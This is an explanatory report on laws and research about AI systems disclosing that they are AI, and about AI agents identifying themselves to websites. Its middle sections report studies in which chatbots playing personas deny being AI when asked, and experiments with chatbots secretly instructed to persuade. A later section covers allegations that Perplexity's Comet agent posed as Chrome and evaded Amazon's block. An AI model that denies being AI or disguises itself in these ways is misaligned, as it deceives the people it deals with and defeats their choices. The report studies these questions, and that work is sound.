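Drone pilots had to comply with the FAA's Remote ID rule from 16 September 2023, but the agency held off enforcement for six months, partly because broadcast modules were hard to buy. Since March 2024 it has been able to fine pilots who do not comply or take away their licences. Compliance is difficult to measure because a Remote ID receiver detects only the drones that are broadcasting. Calculating a compliance rate requires radar or another sensor that also detects the others, and a rate measured near one airport may not hold for a city park. Enforcement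 also depends on local police, and the US Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that the police agencies it spoke to had limited knowledge of Remote ID.

A drone that fails to broadcast keeps its legal protection, whereas a stateless ship may lose its protection in the American view. US federal law treats the drone as an aircraft and makes destroying it a crime, except when agencies authorised by Congress bring down threatening drones. The pilot faces the penalty for the missing signal, and a landowner who shoots the drone down can be prosecuted whether or not it was broadcasting.

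## Laws that make bots say they are bots

Unlike Remote ID, bot disclosure only needs to reach the person dealing with the machine. The main laws differ in what triggers the duty, when the notice is due, what form it must take and what a business risks by not giving it.

| | What triggers the duty | When the notice is due | What the notice must be like | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1001 | Using a bot online to deceive someone into a purchase or to sway a vote | No set time | Clear and conspicuous | None of its own |
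| Utah | A consumer's clear question, or high-risk use of AI by a licensed professional | On request, or at the start for professionals | Prominent, for professionals | Fine of up to $2,500 per violation |
| Maine | Using a chatbot in trade in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer | No set time | Clear and conspicuous | Same as for other unfair trade practices |
| Companion-chatbot laws in twelve states | Offering a chatbot for ongoing, human-like conversation | At the start, repeatedly or continuously, depending on the state | Clear and conspicuous | Varies |
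| EU, Article 50(1) | Providing an AI system that interacts directly with people, unless this is obvious | By the first interaction | Clear, distinguishable and accessible | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

### State laws in the United States

California passed SB 1001 in 2018, when the main worry was that bots would deceive people in online sales and elections. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online to mislead a person in California about the bot's artificial identity, with the aim of deceiving that person about the content of the communication to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable under the section.

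A prosecutor therefore has to prove a good deal about what the bot's user intended, which may often be hard, according to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026). Suppose a shop gives its chatbot a woman's name and photograph, but everything the chatbot says about the products is true. The shop has misled customers about what they are talking to, but arguably not about the content of the conversation, so it may not have broken California's law.

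The same chatbot would probably break Maine's law. Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot to engage in trade* (2025) requires a business to give notice if its chatbot may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, even if the business did not intend to mislead anyone. According to DLA Piper, plaintiffs do not have to prove that the chatbot misled or injured anyone.

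SB 1001 applies only online, so it does not cover telephone calls. Under a separate California rule, a live person must introduce any call from an automatic dialling device, name the business, ask for consent to play the recorded message and say whether the message uses an artificial voice. *AB 410* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes this rule in its analysis of a bill that would have extended SB 1001 to bots used for any purpose, if people could mistake them for humans. The bill would also have made bots answer truthfully when asked what they are, and let public prosecutors seek civil penalties. A committee held the bill back on 29 August 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

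Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generally requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it only when a consumer makes a "clear and unambiguous request". This resembles the rule in *Davis v. United States* that police may ignore an unclear mention of a lawyer. Licensed professionals must disclose AI without being asked at the start of a high-risk interaction, such as one that collects health data or gives legal advice. Any business can protect itself from enforcement by having its AI identify itself as AI at the start of the interaction and throughout. A business cannot defend itself against a consumer-protection claim by blaming the AI for a false statement.

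According to the law firm Alston & Bird, Utah's 2025 amendments narrowed both duties. The duty to answer no longer covers dealings with other businesses or with employees, and the professionals' duty now applies only to high-risk interactions.

Even in states without a bot law, federal law against deceptive trade often requires disclosure. According to DLA Piper, it does so when customers do not expect a chatbot and knowing about it would probably affect what they choose or do.

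Companion chatbots hold continuing, human-like conversations, often as a friend or romantic partner. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) covers laws in force in New York, California and Hawaii, and nine more due to take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are communicating with AI. Washington's goes furthest because it requires providers to prevent the chatbot from expressly telling any user that it is human, while several other states require this only for minors.

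People who use companion apps usually know they are talking to software, so the notice is mostly a reminder. Lawmakers were more worried about harms such as emotional dependency than about commercial deception, and all twelve laws also require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A single notice on the first day is unlikely to help someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year. The repeated notices that some states require are probably better for this purpose.

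### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(1) has applied since 2 August 2026. It places the duty on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. California, Utah and Maine instead regulate whoever uses the bot. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) set out four conditions, all of which a system must meet before the duty applies:

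1. It is an AI system, which leaves out simple automatic replies such as traditional out-of-office emails.
2. Its provider intends it to interact, so that people can give it input and it can respond.
3. The interaction is direct, with no human passing on the AI's output.
4. The other party is a human being.

An employee doesn't trigger the duty to disclose if she uses AI to help draft a reply, reviews the draft properly and sends it herself. But a company cannot avoid disclosure merely because an employee could have stepped in.

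Article 50(1) covers AI agents that can interact with the people who instruct them or with others they encounter while doing a task, such as booking a table or negotiating a contract. The Commission expects agents to disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. The article mentions only the disclosure that they are artificial, so a provider could argue that requiring agents to say whom they are acting for goes beyond the law.

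A provider often cannot predict whom its agent will deal with. The Commission therefore wants providers to build agents that identify themselves wherever they are reasonably likely to interact with a human. For example, an agent that emails a restaurant should disclose that it is AI, because an employee may read the email.

The disclosure duty in Article 50(1) does not cover contact between machines, because it exists to help people make informed decisions and avoid relying too much on AI. If a shopping agent queries another company's pricing system and nobody is meant to see the exchange, no person needs to be notified. The duty does apply when one agent in a group writes to a customer. Article 50(1) therefore does little to help a website owner tell which automated visitors are AI agents.

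Providers do not have to disclose that a system is AI if this is obvious, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly, requiring that an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, as does a character in a single-player video game if every player would recognise it as AI, but a help-desk chatbot on a public website does not. Providers cannot rely on the exception if children, elderly people or others less familiar with AI may use the system and find its nature less obvious. A second exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, so police may use an undercover AI agent.

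The Act does not prescribe wording. The Commission accepts "You are interacting with an AI system", but not a vague reference to an "assistant", a line in the terms and conditions, or a watermark that only software can detect. On the telephone, a distinctive tone is not enough without spoken words. One prominent notice is usually enough, with reminders in riskier settings such as financial advice or AI companions. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks.

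The European Commission approved the text of its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duty took effect. It planned to adopt the guidelines formally once all the translations were ready.

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and anyone affected can complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. No fine or other enforcement action under Article 50(1) appears to have become public in its first four months.

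### Whether models admit to being AI

A business can put a notice on its own website, but a fraudster who builds a bot on the same model will leave the notice out. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes training models to say they are AI whenever someone directly asks. It argues that this would work over the telephone, where there is no screen for a label, and would let people enjoy role-play without constant interruptions. A chatbot could answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" but would have to answer truthfully if the user asked whether it was human.

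The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six models in text and two of those in speech. They asked each model 20 versions of the question under 35 sets of instructions and repeated each combination ten times, which gave 7,000 text cases per model. Another model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 99% of a sample of 200. An evasive answer counted as a failure to disclose.

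| Instructions to the model | Result in text |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Almost 100% disclosure for most models |
| Play a named person, such as a 20-year-old called Jane | Under 50% for most models |
| Play the person and never break character | Lower still |
| Play the person and never admit to being AI | Below 1.5% for every model |

Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the start of the instructions did not solve the problem. In the two models tested this way, disclosure stayed below 25% when the instructions also told the model to hide that it was AI. The second row is more worrying for ordinary businesses, because a company may give its chatbot a human name without meaning to deceive anyone.

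The study used single questions in English, and some of its models, such as GPT-4o, were already old. *RealityTest* (2026), a larger benchmark involving some of the same researchers, tested 17 text models and 6 speech models in five languages. The models played realistic roles, such as a bank's customer-service agent, with no instructions about disclosure. When people directly asked whether they were talking to an AI, text models disclosed it between 8% and 92% of the time, and speech models between 10% and 57%. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed it in 13% of cases and its later GPT-5.1 in 86%. Newer models do not always disclose more often. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 66% of cases, and its smaller, older Claude Haiku 4.5 in 92%. A single instruction to conceal their identity reduced even the best models' disclosure rates to below 30%.

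Professional roles cause a similar problem. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested sixteen openly available models by giving them roles such as neurosurgeon and asking about their knowledge and expertise. At the first question, models acknowledged being AI in 35.4% of answers when playing a financial adviser, but in only 3.8% when playing a neurosurgeon. Telling models to answer honestly if asked about their true nature raised disclosure across the audit from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to be honest raised it only to 26.2%. The questions did not ask directly whether the model was AI, so not every failure to disclose was a denial. Even so, a patient who asks a "surgeon" where it trained would presumably want to know that it is AI.

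*RealityTest* also reveals a weakness in Utah's rule. The researchers asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to a human or a machine. They asked directly in only 31% of their responses. In others, they asked questions such as "Are you married?" or "Can we video call?", and 37% of responses contained no clear attempt to find out. People were less direct in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match. Under Utah's law, a business could ignore most of these attempts because they are not clear requests. A duty to disclose at the start protects people who are too polite to ask and those who never suspect anything.

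### The case for disclosure

The argument from autonomy is that people are entitled to decide whether to deal with a machine and what to tell it. Someone might discuss a debt with a sympathetic employee but not with software that stores every word. Disclosure also protects against manipulation, because a bot that makes up a childhood or a sick relative can exploit sympathy that people might not feel if they knew it was a program.

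Gausen and colleagues warn that if bots are hard to detect, people may also become suspicious of everyone they meet by text or telephone. False surrenders similarly make captors suspicious of people who surrender. Uncertainty about bots is already common. In a survey of 503 people in Britain for *RealityTest*, 62.6% recalled wondering whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service.

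A disclosure law can only partly restore this trust, because fraudsters will ignore it. It could even help them if people get so used to notices from honest companies that they assume any caller who doesn't give one is human. The California committee expected instead that people would learn from frequent notices how common bots are and become more careful. There seems to be little evidence for either effect yet.

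### What disclosure costs

Two experiments from 2019 suggested that bots are less effective when people know they are bots. Luo and colleagues studied sales calls to customers and found that disclosing the bot's identity cut purchases by more than 79%. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) cites this study as the first large experiment on AI sales. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Bots got more cooperation than humans did when players believed the bots were human, but lost this advantage when players knew they were playing with bots.

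These results show that people cared whether they were dealing with a bot, though one can also read them as a case against disclosure, since customers turned down a product they would otherwise have bought and players missed out on gains from cooperation. If most buyers would have refused had they known, the seller was profiting from their ignorance.

The sales result also suggests how large a penalty has to be to make businesses disclose their bots. Suppose an undisclosed bot makes a sale on 10% of its calls, at a profit of $100 each. If disclosure cut sales by 79%, the business would lose about $8 per call. A fine of $2,500, the most that Utah allows for a violation, would outweigh this if the authorities fined more than about one undisclosed call in 300. A law with no penalty of its own, like SB 1001, does little to offset the profit from not disclosing.

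### Whether a label changes anything

A different objection, based on newer experiments, is that telling people they are talking to AI hardly affects them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this in the last week of July, just before Article 50 took effect. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for a particular position. Everyone used the same chatbot, but one group saw no label, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's aim and instructions.

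Support for the chatbot's position rose by about the same amount without a label (12.6 points on a 100-point scale) as with the AI label (13.1 points). When people also saw the chatbot's aim and instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points, and they argued back more and thought less of the campaign behind the chatbot.

The AI label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. Between 98% and 99% of every group knew this, including the group that saw no label. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about labelling an AI caller that passes for human. It also required everyone to chat for at least two rounds, so it could not measure how many people would have left immediately, as Luo's customers could.

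Two other studies make the result harder to dismiss. Boissin and colleagues (2025), cited by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, found that conversations were about equally persuasive whether people thought their partner was an AI or a human. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. So the 2019 finding on purchases may not extend to political persuasion, where a good argument can work whoever makes it. None of the three studies repeated the sales experiment, so they do not overturn its finding.

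A defender of labels can reply that they were meant to do more than reduce persuasion. A person who knows she is talking to a bot can leave, ask for a human or keep a medical problem private, even if the label does not make the bot's message about tax policy less persuasive.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also conclude that regulators should require disclosure of intent as well as AI status. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name their sponsors. Their evidence is promising but probably overstates the benefit, because participants saw a card quoting the chatbot's instruction to conceal its persuasive goal, which would make almost anyone suspicious. A real campaign that had to publish its instructions would delete that line. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the line's effect from that of the rest of the card. They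 also acknowledge that a campaign could lie about its purpose, so they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

A general warning about a bot's intent may not be enough for people to recognise its persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an online shopping experiment, some participants were told that the chatbot would promote certain products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each one. The researchers concluded that this did not make the chatbot's persuasion recognisable to them. Perhaps such warnings are too easy to ignore, and people need to know specifically what a bot is trying to get them to do.

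Hidden intent may also do less harm in everyday use than in a laboratory conversation about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people recruited to use a chatbot platform. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation, because the subject seldom arose. This is reassuring about general-purpose assistants, but not about bots that contact people specifically to sell or campaign, because those bots can raise the subject themselves.

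### The free-speech objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, objected that California's proposed rule for all bots would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It argued that the state has no significant interest in making bots in general identify themselves, as opposed to bots used to deceive people. American courts treat forcing people to speak as seriously as forcing them to be silent. Humans write the code for bots, and some chatbots only deliver answers that a person wrote in advance, so making a satirist attach a notice to her bot restricts her own speech.

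The California committee replied that generative AI is different because nobody chooses its particular words. It relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that technology may weaken the connection between an algorithm's output and a human's right to speak. It also quoted the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who says that AI, like a toaster, has no First Amendment rights.

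This part of the reply is not very convincing, because the toaster's owner has rights, and the bill would have placed the duty on the person who uses the bot. The committee conceded that when someone carefully shapes a bot's output to express her own views, the law may affect her freedom of speech.

The committee's better argument is that the notice is short and factual, and that a bot may discuss any subject once it has identified itself. The committee cited a 2018 appeals court decision to support its view that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements. But that case concerned a New York rule requiring charities to report their donors to the state, and the Supreme Court struck down a similar California rule in 2021. Telling people that they are talking to a bot is closer to labelling a product than to exposing a charity's donors, which was the issue in both cases.

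The objection is weakest against SB 1001, which applies only to deception aimed at a sale or a vote, and against laws like Maine's, which cover only trade. It is stronger against a rule that covers every bot. The committee's amendments would have partly answered it by exempting bots under human oversight and bots that nobody would mistake for a person. A satirist would then have had to disclose a bot that she left to argue with strangers overnight, but not one whose posts she reviewed before publishing them.

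## How AI agents identify themselves to websites

Bot disclosure laws protect people who deal with machines, but a shopping agent usually deals first with a web server. The server's owner may want to know whether a visitor is a customer, a customer's AI agent or a program copying the whole site to train an AI model. Every visitor gives the server some clues about what it is, but most of these clues are easy to fake.

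| What the server can check | What it may learn | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | The name and version of the visiting software | Any program can send another program's string |
| Network address | Which network the request came from | The agent may be using a home connection |
| Account login | Whose account the visitor is using | The customer may have let an agent log in |
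| Signed request | Which key signed the request | The key's owner may still mean harm |

With each request, a browser or agent sends a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software. Most browsers' strings still begin with "Mozilla", the code name of Netscape's browser. In the 1990s some sites sent their better pages only to Netscape, so rival browsers copied the name. AI agents have the same reason to copy a browser's string if sites turn away visitors that identify themselves as agents.

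A website can also use a file called robots.txt to list which automated programs should stay away and which pages they should avoid. These rules are requests, and a program that ignores them can still load the pages. Under the 2022 standard that defines the file, the rules are not a form of access authorisation. Some developers argue that they are meant for crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, and not for an agent fetching one page that its user asked for.

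Network addresses are harder to fake, because the server sends its reply to the address the visitor gave. A company can publish the addresses its agents use, so that a server can check whether a visitor claiming to be one of those agents is genuine. This doesn't help with an agent that runs on a customer's computer, since the request comes from the customer's address. Some crawler operators also send their requests through home internet connections to look like ordinary visitors.

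### A signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth, a method under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, lets an agent sign its requests with the same kind of digital signature as the ICRC's digital emblem. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025. Suppose a company that runs agents under the domain agent.example sends one to shop.example:

1. The company creates a pair of keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a standard address on agent.example.
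2. The agent prepares to ask for a page. Its software lists the details that the signature will cover, including the shop's domain, the place to find the public key, the time of signing and an expiry time.
3. The software signs the list with the secret key and attaches the list and the signature to the request.
4. The shop's server gets the public key from agent.example, unless it already has a copy. It checks that the signature matches the key, has not expired and was made for shop.example.
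5. If the signature is valid, the server applies whatever rule the shop has set for agent.example. It might admit the agent, limit how many pages it can load, or refuse it.

Someone who intercepts the request cannot use the signature at another shop, because it covers shop.example's domain. The expiry time limits how long they could reuse it at shop.example.

A valid signature proves that someone with agent.example's secret key recently signed a request to this shop, but not that the agent is well behaved or that a customer authorised the purchase. Proving authorisation would take a separate credential. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. But the shop can then block that key without blocking anyone else's agents, which it cannot do if the fraudster's agent identifies itself as Chrome. A missing signature proves very little, because people's browsers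 don't sign their requests either.

### What Amazon said Comet was hiding

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in AI agent, the Assistant. A customer can tell the Assistant to buy something on Amazon, and it will do so through the customer's own account.

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for example in the user-agent string. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block its Comet assistant. Amazon alleged that Comet instead identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon also alleged that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity, within 24 hours, released a version of Comet that evaded it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

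On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing "to operate transparently" (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued a few days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In its complaint, quoted on the blog Educated Guesswork, the company argued that agents must identify themselves so that it can ensure they do not put its customers at risk.

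Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, argued that an agent acting for a user should be treated the same as the user, according to Parameter's *Amazon (AMZN) Stock*. The company said that customers' login details stayed on their own devices. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) adds that Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to suppress a competing AI product.

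The Assistant follows instructions from Perplexity as well as from the customer. It sends screenshots of the customer's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. A shop has a fair interest in knowing that another company is seeing its customers' account pages and directing their purchases. This weakens Srinivas's argument, which is appealing because people already use software to shop, and a blind customer's screen reader does not have to identify itself to the shop.

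Amazon's safety argument has a weakness too. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms also restrict agents to the public parts of the site. An agent that complied with Amazon's request to identify itself would therefore lose access to the customer's account, even if it was safe.

### The injunction and the appeal

On 9 March 2026 a federal district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the Assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation and that the customers' permission was not enough. A 2016 decision involving Facebook and a company called Power Ventures supported this reasoning.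 In it, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform can shut out a third party even if users have willingly shared their passwords with the third party.

The injunction never took effect, because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal. According to a Reuters report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung said at the hearing that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy" and suggested that the user might be giving a key to Perplexity, which then enters Amazon's computers.

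The Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity on 4 August 2026. McCarthy (2026) quotes the main steps of the opinion in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The CFAA applies to a person who accesses a computer without authorisation. The court reasoned that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it cannot be the one accessing Amazon. Perplexity was not accessing Amazon either, because customers were doing so from their own computers, using its tool. The court also relied on the rule that judges should read unclear criminal laws narrowly, since Amazon's theory could have made ordinary customers criminals for using agents. The California claim failed for the same reasons.

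The ruling did not depend on whether Comet had disguised itself. If Perplexity never accessed Amazon's computers, it could not have accessed them without authorisation, whatever the user-agent string said. How the agent identified itself therefore did not determine whether this law was broken, and was not even important evidence.

But the decision depended heavily on how Comet works. An agent that runs in its developer's data centre and connects to Amazon from there might lead to a different result, even if the customer asked for the same purchase. Developers therefore have a reason to build agents that connect from the customer's computer. It seems odd for a shop's rights to depend on a design choice that neither the shop nor the customer may notice, but this is hard to avoid when the law is worded in terms of "access".

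The judges limited their holding to the CFAA and the facts before them. They did not hold that Amazon must serve AI agents, and they noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. That could shift the legal risk from Perplexity to its customers. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that people could accidentally incur serious liability if they had to check every site's terms before sending an agent there. He also acknowledges that Amazon had clearly refused these visits and that the law might reasonably support its refusal.

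### Where the dispute stands

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left it in place on 10 September.

Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the district court finds that the appeals court misunderstood how Comet connects to Amazon, the hacking claim could become important again. The district court appears not to have ruled on the amended complaint by early December 2026, so the Assistant may still shop on Amazon, and whether its users break their contracts by letting it is unsettled.

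In the same week, Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent cannot see users' passwords. Amazon evidently recognised Muse without any declaration, at least for a time, but its experience with Comet suggests that such blocks may not last.

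An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which the spokesperson said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison works best for a service that advertises a shop's goods and takes orders from the public. It fits less well when a customer has an agent buy printer ink through her existing account, which is more like sending a friend with a shopping list.

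### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

The Ninth Circuit was interpreting a law from 1986, and Congress could write a new one. On 23 July 2026, Republicans Laurel Lee and Gus Bilirakis and Democrat Valerie Foushee introduced H.R. 9915. News publishers and Reddit support the bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Lee’s bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots* (2026).

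The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) defines a bot as software that accesses a website or other online source in any way, including by indexing it or copying its content. The definition expressly includes AI agents and, read literally, ordinary web browsers. A "stealth bot" is one that does not disclose its identity and purpose beforehand, including through an accurate user-agent string and a statement of what it will do with the content.

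The bill has two prohibitions:

1. Nobody may send a stealth bot to a site in a way that is reasonably likely to "damage, impair, or burden" the site's technical or commercial operation.
2. Nobody may intentionally make a bot look like a human visitor if the bot's work is connected with generative AI.

A small script that checks one price a day without identifying itself would probably break neither rule. An AI agent that deliberately posed as a person using Chrome could break the second, even if it caused the site no trouble. The word "commercial" could make the first rule very broad. A shop that earns money from advertising could argue that an agent burdens its business by going straight to the cheapest product and ignoring the adverts.

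The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could seek up to $53,000 per violation, and states could sue for damages on behalf of their residents. The bill does not specify whether each page request counts as a separate violation. If each one does, an agent that opened twenty pages on one shopping trip could expose the person responsible to a penalty of more than $1 million.

New York's legislature passed a narrower bill on 5 June 2026. Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*, explain that it would protect only news sources and would let publishers use subpoenas to find out who sent a crawler, without first filing a lawsuit. They also doubt that all the required information would fit in a user-agent string.

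| | Federal bill | New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sites protected | Any website or online service | News sources with at least 1,000 monthly users in New York |
| Bots covered | Any software that accesses a site | Any software that accesses a site |
| Harm required | A likely burden on the site, but none for disguising an AI bot as human | A burden on the news source or economic harm |
| Who can sue | The FTC and the states | The state attorney general |
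| Maximum civil penalty | $53,000 per violation | $15,000 per day for each violation |

Neither bill had become law when lawyers last reviewed them. The New York bill was still waiting for the governor's signature on 13 October. The federal bill was still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 23 September, according to Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

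### Visitors who need to come unannounced

Suppose a researcher suspects that an online shop charges people more in some neighbourhoods. She uses software to visit the shop from what appear to be different places and compares the prices. If she included her name and the study's purpose with each visit, the shop could show her the same price every time. Volkswagen did something similar by installing software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

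Brown lists others with reasons to stay hidden, including security researchers looking for weaknesses, lawyers gathering evidence and journalists who do not want to alert the subject of an investigation. Re:Create, a copyright-reform coalition, argues that the federal bill would endanger such reporting. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supported Perplexity in court, points out that journalists and researchers also use tools that work through volunteers' accounts, much as Comet does. A rule that gave the volunteers' permission no legal effect could end that work.

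Publishers can reasonably reply that when their sites receive millions of anonymous requests, they cannot tell a university study from a company copying articles for resale, and they pay for the computing power either way. The bill's supporters can add that a careful researcher who makes few requests and uses no generative AI would seldom break either prohibition. The first prohibition requires a burden caused by the way the bot visits the site, so sales lost after an embarrassing news story should not count. But this defence is weaker for researchers who use AI agents, because the second prohibition requires no burden.

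The bill has no exemption for research or journalism and gives the FTC no power to add one by regulation, so Congress would have to write it. Basing the exemption on profession would leave officials to decide who counts as a journalist. It would be better to base it on conduct, for example by exempting people who make a modest number of requests to investigate a site's behaviour, do not use the content to train or run a commercial AI product, and keep records of their visits. AI companies would have a reason to describe their crawling as research, but the limits on volume and use would make that harder.

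A registry like the one behind Remote ID for drones would not solve this problem. The researcher's agent could send a number while the registry kept her name secret, but if the number marked her as a researcher, the shop would still know when to behave well. She needs to be able to visit without any special mark and show her records afterwards.

### When identifying an agent gets it blocked

Security researchers and journalists are a small share of visitors. Most agents have no reason to hide from a shop that would treat them fairly, but neither bill requires sites to admit agents that identify themselves. A shop could use the declaration to block every agent except its own, or to block only agents made by its competitors. The disclosure duty would then strengthen large platforms' control over how people shop.

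One response is to pair the duty to identify with a non-discrimination rule. A shop could still turn away agents that overload its servers, commit fraud or mishandle passwords, but it would have to hold its own agent to the same standards. It could not refuse an agent that meets those standards just because a rival made it. Amazon's stated reason for wanting identification would still be met, but identification would no longer give it a commercial advantage.

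A shop can nearly always find a security reason to exclude a competitor, so regulators would need to check whether it enforced the same standard against its own products and partners. The rule would burden small sites, which may not be able to afford to serve large numbers of agents or assess each one. A legislature could limit it to the largest platforms, whose refusal leaves customers with few alternatives. Even these platforms can fairly object to having to open customer accounts to a company they have no contract with, so the rule would have to settle who pays when an agent orders the wrong thing.

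It is hard to measure how many agents identify themselves, because undeclared agents appear in a site's records as human visitors. A survey of robots.txt files can show how many sites ask agents to stay away, but not how many block them. The best test would send two otherwise identical agents to the same sites, one declared and one posing as a person with a browser, and compare how often each got in. Under the second prohibition in H.R. 9915, a researcher who ran that test with AI agents could face a penalty for the undeclared one.

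## What it takes to identify an AI agent and its principal

A website can tell from a signed web request whose key an agent used, but not which agent sent the request or for whom. Suppose a caterer asks her AI agent to hire sixty folding chairs for Saturday. She subscribes to the agent from a company that builds it on company A's model. The agent starts three sub-agents. Two run on company A's model, comparing prices and reading reviews. The third runs on company B's model and checks whether a small hire firm has chairs in stock. It checks several times a second, all morning, until the firm's website crashes and the firm loses a day's bookings.

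An identifier attached to those requests could refer to at least five things:

| What it refers to | What the hire firm would learn | Why that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Company B's model was involved | Very many other customers use the same model |
| The running instance | Which copy sent the requests | The copy stopped running when it finished |
| The account | Who pays company B | That is the agent company, not the caterer |
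| The deployment | Which product, instructions and tools | All the agent company's customers may share them |
| The person | The caterer asked for the chairs | She may not be at fault |

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, draw similar distinctions between a model, a configured agent, a running process and the authority a person has delegated. They warn that confusing these leads to solutions that don't fit the problem. According to figures they cite, 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared keys, so an account may not even show which of an organisation's agents acted.

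The hire firm cannot see the facts that determine who is at fault. The caterer may have told her agent to keep checking until chairs appeared, the agent company may have set no limit on requests, or company B's model may have ignored a limit. The identifier therefore has to lead to a party that holds the records and that a court can order to produce them, whether or not that party is at fault. The agent company's name and an instance number would be enough, provided the company can match that number to a customer.

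### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identity links an AI's actions to an accountable human. Thick identity sorts models, instances and sub-agents into distinct, lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the AI itself.

Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity is not enough. If a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage and the law could punish only Walmart, the law would not deter the employee, who knows his own plans and can most easily abandon them. People who use AI agents also cannot watch every decision the agents make, since they use agents to avoid that work. Arbel and colleagues think legal penalties would influence AI agents, conscious or not, because the agents already adjust their plans to costs and obstacles.

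A penalty deters only if it falls on the right target. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will accept the punishment while Betty carries on. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, and only the twins' goals distinguish the cases.

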